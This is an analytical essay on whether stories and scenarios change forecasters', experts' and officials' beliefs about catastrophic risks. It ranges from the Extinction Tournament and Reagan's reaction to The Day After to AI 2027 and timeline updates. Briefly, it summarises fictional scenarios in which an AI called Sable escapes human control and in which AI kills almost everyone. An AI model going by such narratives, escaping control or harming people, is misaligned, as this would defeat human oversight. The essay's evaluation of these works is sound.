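**The quality of the arguments.** Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly by asking people to cover at least 15 questions each, and he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The institute says its experts included well-published AI researchers, but each participant met only a few of the others. McCluskey's main success was with someone who doubted that AI could ever understand cause and effect. That person became less sure after McCluskey pointed them to the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl, but probably had other objections that never came up.

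Other participants recalled that people were tired by the time the two sides met, and that comment threads were a poor way to discuss such a complicated subject. These are good reasons not to treat the tournament as a test of the best possible argument. But the 2023 project covered one topic, used video calls and allowed far more time, and the sceptics' estimates still moved by only 0.02 percentage points.

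**Worldviews.** People with different starting assumptions can each respond rationally to the same argument and still disagree. A long chain of reasoning won't persuade someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning, even if each step is good. The AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent, so the division is not limited to superforecasters. However, "worldview" can become a label for any disagreement that remains unexplained, and neither project tested whether changing people's worldviews changed their estimates.

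The participants had too little new evidence to change each other's minds. The superforecasters and experts gave similar answers where there was a clear historical record. They disagreed mostly about things that had never happened, such as AI catastrophes and engineered pandemics. Most of what they could offer was interpretation, and many of the 2023 participants probably knew the standard arguments already. The sceptics also said what would change their minds, but it was mostly evidence that nobody could produce in a discussion.

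The last two explanations seem the strongest, and they work together. People with different worldviews need a lot of evidence to agree, and there is very little about unprecedented risks. Social influence may matter as well. One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among trusted peers suggests surprising new information. If so, a sceptic might learn more from seeing another sceptic change their mind than from the argument that caused the change.

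The probabilities may also make the two sides look further apart than they are in practice. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another believed that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Persuading such people to support precautions may not require changing their estimates.

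Small probabilities are also hard to state reliably. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. Forecasters are probably more consistent, but some of the difference between 0.1% and 1% may reflect how people use numbers rather than what they believe.

### When the forecasts came due

Some of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of them and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened, and is based on the institute's article *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest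 existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

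The experts had given each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. Multiplying these ratios together would be wrong, because fast progress in AI made all four outcomes more likely at once. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million.

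These results are modest evidence that the experts understood the near future of AI better. A superforecaster could reasonably have become somewhat more worried on seeing them, but there is little sign that many did. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute contacted a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most had not changed their minds. That was before the Olympiad result, and the group was too small to represent the rest. The 2025 analysis compared people's accuracy with their long-term forecasts from 2022, so it can't show whether anyone has changed their view since.

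It did find almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. A communicator therefore can't settle the argument by saying that the more worried or the less worried forecasters have the better record.

There is also reason to expect missed forecasts of AI progress to change long-term estimates only a little. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that *artificial general intelligence*, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even if the test scores had fully convinced them that such AI was coming within decades, most of their disagreement with people who put the risk at 20% would have remained. AI Impacts' surveys before and after ChatGPT showed a similar pattern among AI researchers.

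More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### The comparison nobody made

No tournament has compared stories with arguments. Participants in the persuasion tournament could presumably defend their forecasts however they liked, but nobody assigned some of them to use scenarios and others to use plain reasons. The failure of four months of debate therefore doesn't show that a story would have worked better. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions for future research include what role different "stories" about how AI development might go play, and whether they affect people's forecasts.

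A fair test would give some forecasters a scenario and others a plain account of the same steps, with the same evidence. It would need a lot of people. Even with all 169 tournament participants split into two equal groups, researchers could have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations or more, far larger than the average difference between stories and other messages in the pooled experiments. The forecasters would also have to give probabilities for all the possible outcomes. Otherwise, a scenario that made people think every outcome was more likely, as Tetlock's did, would look like a success.

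## Stories that reached experts and officials

The evidence about stories that reached powerful people comes from diaries, official records and recollections, not experiments. These sources can show that someone encountered a story, what they wrote about it and what the government did next, but not what the government would have done without it.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, lists films and television dramas about nuclear war going back to the 1950s. Hardly anyone credits *World War III*, a 1982 NBC miniseries, with changing a policy. With so many films and so many policy changes, a few films would come out shortly before a change even if films had no influence.

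### The Day After and Ronald Reagan

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about ordinary people in Kansas and Missouri before and after a nuclear attack. President Reagan had watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October. In his diary that day, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed".

Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, says in an interview quoted in JoBlo's *Did 1983’s The Day After prevent a nuclear war?* that the film changed Reagan's mind about nuclear war and led him to sign the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast* also credits the film with changing Reagan's thinking. Some versions of the story include a telegram in which Reagan told Meyer that the film had played a part in the treaty, but Meyer said in 2010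 that the telegram was a myth. Military History Now's *The Day After* (2023) makes a weaker claim, that the film was one of several events in autumn 1983 that changed Reagan's rhetoric and policy.

The diary shows that the film upset Reagan, but not that it changed his policy. He concluded that the country must do everything it could "to have a deterrent" and prevent a nuclear war, which he already believed. On 18 November, he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would "take it over" and say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the broadcast to make that case. Overpeck notes that Reagan continued to insist on new missiles in Europe, and concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on his foreign policy.

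Reagan did become more conciliatory in the following months, but the film was far from the only possible cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Officers brief Reagan on how he would command forces in a nuclear war |
| March 1982 | Reagan watches part of Ivy League 82, an exercise that simulates a nuclear war |
| March 1983 | He announces research on a defence against missiles |
| September 1983 | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner |
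| 10 October 1983 | He watches *The Day After* |
| Early November 1983 | Able Archer, a NATO exercise, alarms the Soviet military |
| 18 November 1983 | Military leaders brief him on the full US plan for nuclear war |
| January 1984 | He gives a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
| December 1987 | He and Mikhail Gorbachev sign the missile treaty |

The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes the early briefings Reagan received nearly two years before he saw the film. He called the 18 November briefing "a most sobering experience".

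Intelligence reports explain one of Reagan's new beliefs, that the Soviets feared an American attack, better than *The Day After* does. In the same diary entry, Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the US ought to tell them nobody intended to do so. According to the National Security Archive, his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that Reagan was bothered by a report from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, on how seriously the Soviets took the idea of an American first strike. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America, as another National Security Archive page shows. *The Day After* barely covers Soviet fears and never makes clear who started the war. Reagan's new belief gave him another reason to talk to Moscow.

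The film may still have made him take the briefings more seriously, but these diary entries don't show that it did. The treaty also came four years later and needed a willing Soviet leader, and Gorbachev did not take power until 1985.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also saw the film. A government adviser who attended the screening told Meyer, a friend of his, that they had sat as if "turned to stone". This account is second-hand and describes only how they looked, and generals who plan for nuclear war presumably already thought it would be terrible.

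### What the broadcast did to the public

In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) studied the film's effect on ordinary viewers by surveying random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the broadcast on the same evening. The film did not transform people's views on nuclear war or defence. The one surprising change was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan, whose re-election Meyer had hoped to prevent.

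Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found more change because they asked different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. After the film, people gave different estimates of the probability of nuclear war and thought they were less likely to survive one. They also felt less able to do anything to prevent a war, yet were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities. The two studies are compatible, since a person can feel much worse about nuclear war without changing their mind about which weapons to buy.

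Many of these changes also occurred among people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity itself had an effect. News events could also explain some of the change. In the week of the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the new American missiles and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks.

Supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons could both use the film because it showed a disaster but not how to prevent it. Overpeck describes two families who watched it for a television news programme. The Bartons, who wanted to freeze nuclear arsenals, thought it would shock complacent people into action. The Levys, who favoured deterrence, thought it was propaganda. Neither family changed its position. A plain argument for a freeze might not have persuaded the Levys either, but the administration could hardly have presented it as an argument for deterrence.

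### WarGames and computer security

In *WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, a teenager looking for computer games connects to a military supercomputer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw it that month and described the plot at a White House meeting. According to Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think."

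That exchange led to more than a year of memos and studies by several agencies. According to an extract from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website, this work culminated in NSDD-145, a confidential directive on protecting the government's communications and computers, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The Modern War Institute at West Point gives the same history, but as a summary of a talk by Kaplan, so it is not independent confirmation.

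Specialists had known about the problem for years. In 1970, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired a committee that reported to the Pentagon on the security of computers that many people could use remotely. The Defense Department set up a computer security centre in 1981 and published standards for secure systems in August 1983. That summer, the public learned that a group of young people from Milwaukee had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The government might well have issued a similar directive without the film.

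Still, the case for the film's influence is stronger than with *The Day After*. Reagan's question came directly from the plot, and Kaplan describes each step from the question to the directive. The film drew Reagan's attention to a danger, and his own experts then told him whether it was real, so the film didn't need to persuade them. Ware had even advised the screenwriters, so a specialist's warning reached a president through the film when he had probably never read the specialist's report.

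Getting attention didn't guarantee a good policy. Many people objected that the directive gave the National Security Agency too much power over civilian computers, and Congress limited that power in 1987.

### The Cobra Event and bioterrorism

Richard Preston's 1998 novel *The Cobra Event* is about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus that spreads like a cold and has features of smallpox. Preston was already known for *The Hot Zone*, a non-fiction book about Ebola. Judith Miller and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported in 1998 that the novel had so alarmed President Clinton that he asked intelligence experts to assess whether it was credible. That May, Clinton announced plans to stockpile medicines and vaccines against a biological attack.

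But Clinton had many other reasons to worry. In 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. Congress began paying for cities to train for such attacks in 1996. In April 1998, a group of scientists including the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg discussed the threat with Clinton at the White House.

The novel may have influenced when Clinton acted or how strongly he felt, but it can't have introduced the government to the subject. The evidence is also weaker than a diary, since officials who talk to reporters may prefer a good anecdote to an account of committee meetings. But if the report is right, Clinton responded much as Reagan had to *WarGames*. Both presidents sensibly asked specialists whether the plot was possible, rather than treating it as evidence that the danger was likely.

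### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project did its own research before writing *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes month by month how companies could automate AI research and quickly build systems far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, developers slow down and keep control. The project published separate papers that explain its forecasts.

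Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, explains their choice of form in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He says most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers aren't trying to represent reality accurately, whereas he and his co-authors were trying to predict what would happen. Working through events in order made them notice things they would otherwise have missed. In one of the war games they used for ideas, for example, players asked their advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. These made treaties easier to enforce, but also let the president test officials' loyalty, which led to an attempted coup.

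Kokotajlo also says that writing down a detailed forecast lets other people hold the author to it. His 2021 scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* turned out to be fairly accurate, which is a reason to take his next scenario more seriously than an untested writer's. However, people are more likely to remember forecasters who got something right.

The team chose the events to be realistic but also wanted the text to be engaging, so the writer Scott Alexander rewrote it several times. More than 100 people commented on a draft, including think-tank staff, congressional staffers and AI policy specialists. The scenario therefore reached informed readers, but their role was to correct the draft, and nobody measured whether their beliefs changed.

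In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the US might need to pause AI development, Vance replied that China might not pause too. That is a reasonable concern, and the scenario itself depicts a race with China. But like Reagan after *The Day After*, Vance did not adopt the policy that many of the frightening story's admirers wanted.

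Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo, summarises the main criticisms of scenario forecasts. Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argue that *AI 2027* hides how much people can still influence events and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The computer scientist Ben Recht says that such forecasts mix evidence with advocacy. The blogger titotal argues that the scenario created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given the errors in the model behind it.

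Titotal's criticism has the most specific evidence behind it. The model used the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a person. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the total time for any number of doublings can never exceed:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

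The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within five years, whether it starts at one minute or one hour. Some people might defend that assumption. Few readers would have noticed it in the story, but a specialist who checked the forecasting papers could find it and object.

Kokotajlo avoids the conjunction fallacy, since he agrees that the exact scenario is extremely unlikely. He hoped other people would write alternatives, so that readers would see a range of possible futures, but a contest for such scenarios drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. His sincerity answers the charge that the scenario was propaganda, but it doesn't fully answer the charge that it looked too certain. An honest best guess can still mislead readers if polished writing makes it seem much better supported than it is.

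### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September 2025, combines stories with plain argument. Its chapters open with parables and then argue that nobody knows how to make a superhuman AI safe. The middle part is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes human control, and the last part argues for an international ban.

AI researchers who reviewed the book disagreed mostly about its substance. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought the first two parts, including the Sable story, were the best explanation of the basic danger for a general audience. But he disliked the last part and thought the book failed to answer some crucial counterarguments. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the sharp line the book draws between today's systems, which people can learn from, and a later one that allows no second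 chance. He expects progress to be more continuous, which was one of the questions the book's parables could not settle for specialists.

Both reviewers had thought about AI risk for years, and their reviews show what they thought of the case but not whether it changed their estimates. There seems to be no published survey of AI researchers' estimates before and after reading the book. The closest measurements come from Soares's talk at Harvard, but few attendees called themselves experts.

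### What experts say changed their minds

AI researchers who have become more worried usually attribute this to what AI systems can do. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He said that recent language models, including one that could explain why a joke was funny, had changed his mind. Another reason he gave was that many copies of a digital system can learn different things at once and share them immediately, which human brains can't do.

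Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, had known the arguments about AI risk for years and had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but by his own account he didn't take the danger seriously enough until ChatGPT appeared. He said he had wanted to feel good about his work, and that thinking about the future of his children and grandson then made him feel he had to act. He credits both evidence and emotion, though the emotion came from thinking about his own family rather than a character in a story.

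In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, writes that the time horizon of AI systems had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. The very large jumps he had thought possible did not happen.

The clearest recent case involves the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier. Kokotajlo, who had expected the soonest arrival, had previously given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.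 Now all of the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

Lifland and colleagues name a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as the biggest single influence. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026.

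An observation that unlikely is a good reason to doubt the model, and they went on to look for what was wrong with it. They also tried several simpler methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgement about what research to do gave July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.

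These methods use overlapping evidence, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks. But the methods do show what the forecasters relied on, which did not include any stories. Their own scenario was still useful because its dates let them calculate that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

### How far to trust these accounts

People are often wrong about why they believe something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12% chose the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position. An AI researcher who credits a graph for their belief about risk could likewise have missed the influence of a novel, a film or a worried friend.

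Experts also have an incentive to say that measurements changed their minds, because this sounds rigorous and crediting a film may make them seem gullible. Their accounts therefore probably understate the influence of stories. Directors and novelists have the opposite incentive, so anecdotes from the film industry probably overstate it.

People who change their minds are also more likely to write about it than people who read the same evidence and keep their view. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several forecasters who, after the METR report, expected powerful AI sooner, but it also notes many sceptics.

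Mowshowitz also doubts that the report should have made so much difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and he thinks many people were changing their minds months later than they should have. If so, the report was partly a prompt rather than new evidence. But an outside evaluator can provide evidence even when it repeats what a company says. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic had said in its filing to sell shares that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company trying to attract investors might say this whether or not it is true, so its statement should change a sceptic's estimate less than METR's investigation does. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.

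Some self-reports deserve more trust than others. Reagan wrote his diary entry on the day he saw the film, so it is better evidence of his reaction than a director's account decades later. Lifland and colleagues had published their forecasts in August, so they couldn't misremember in November what they had believed before. This confirms that they changed their minds and narrows down when, but it doesn't prove why, because new AI models also came out during those three months and the group could see other forecasters becoming more worried.

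In 2025, when progress looked slower than in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later. This also suggests that its forecasters were not merely captivated by their own story, since people who were would probably resist evidence that it was happening too slowly. By April 2026, the project had moved its forecasts earlier again. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028.
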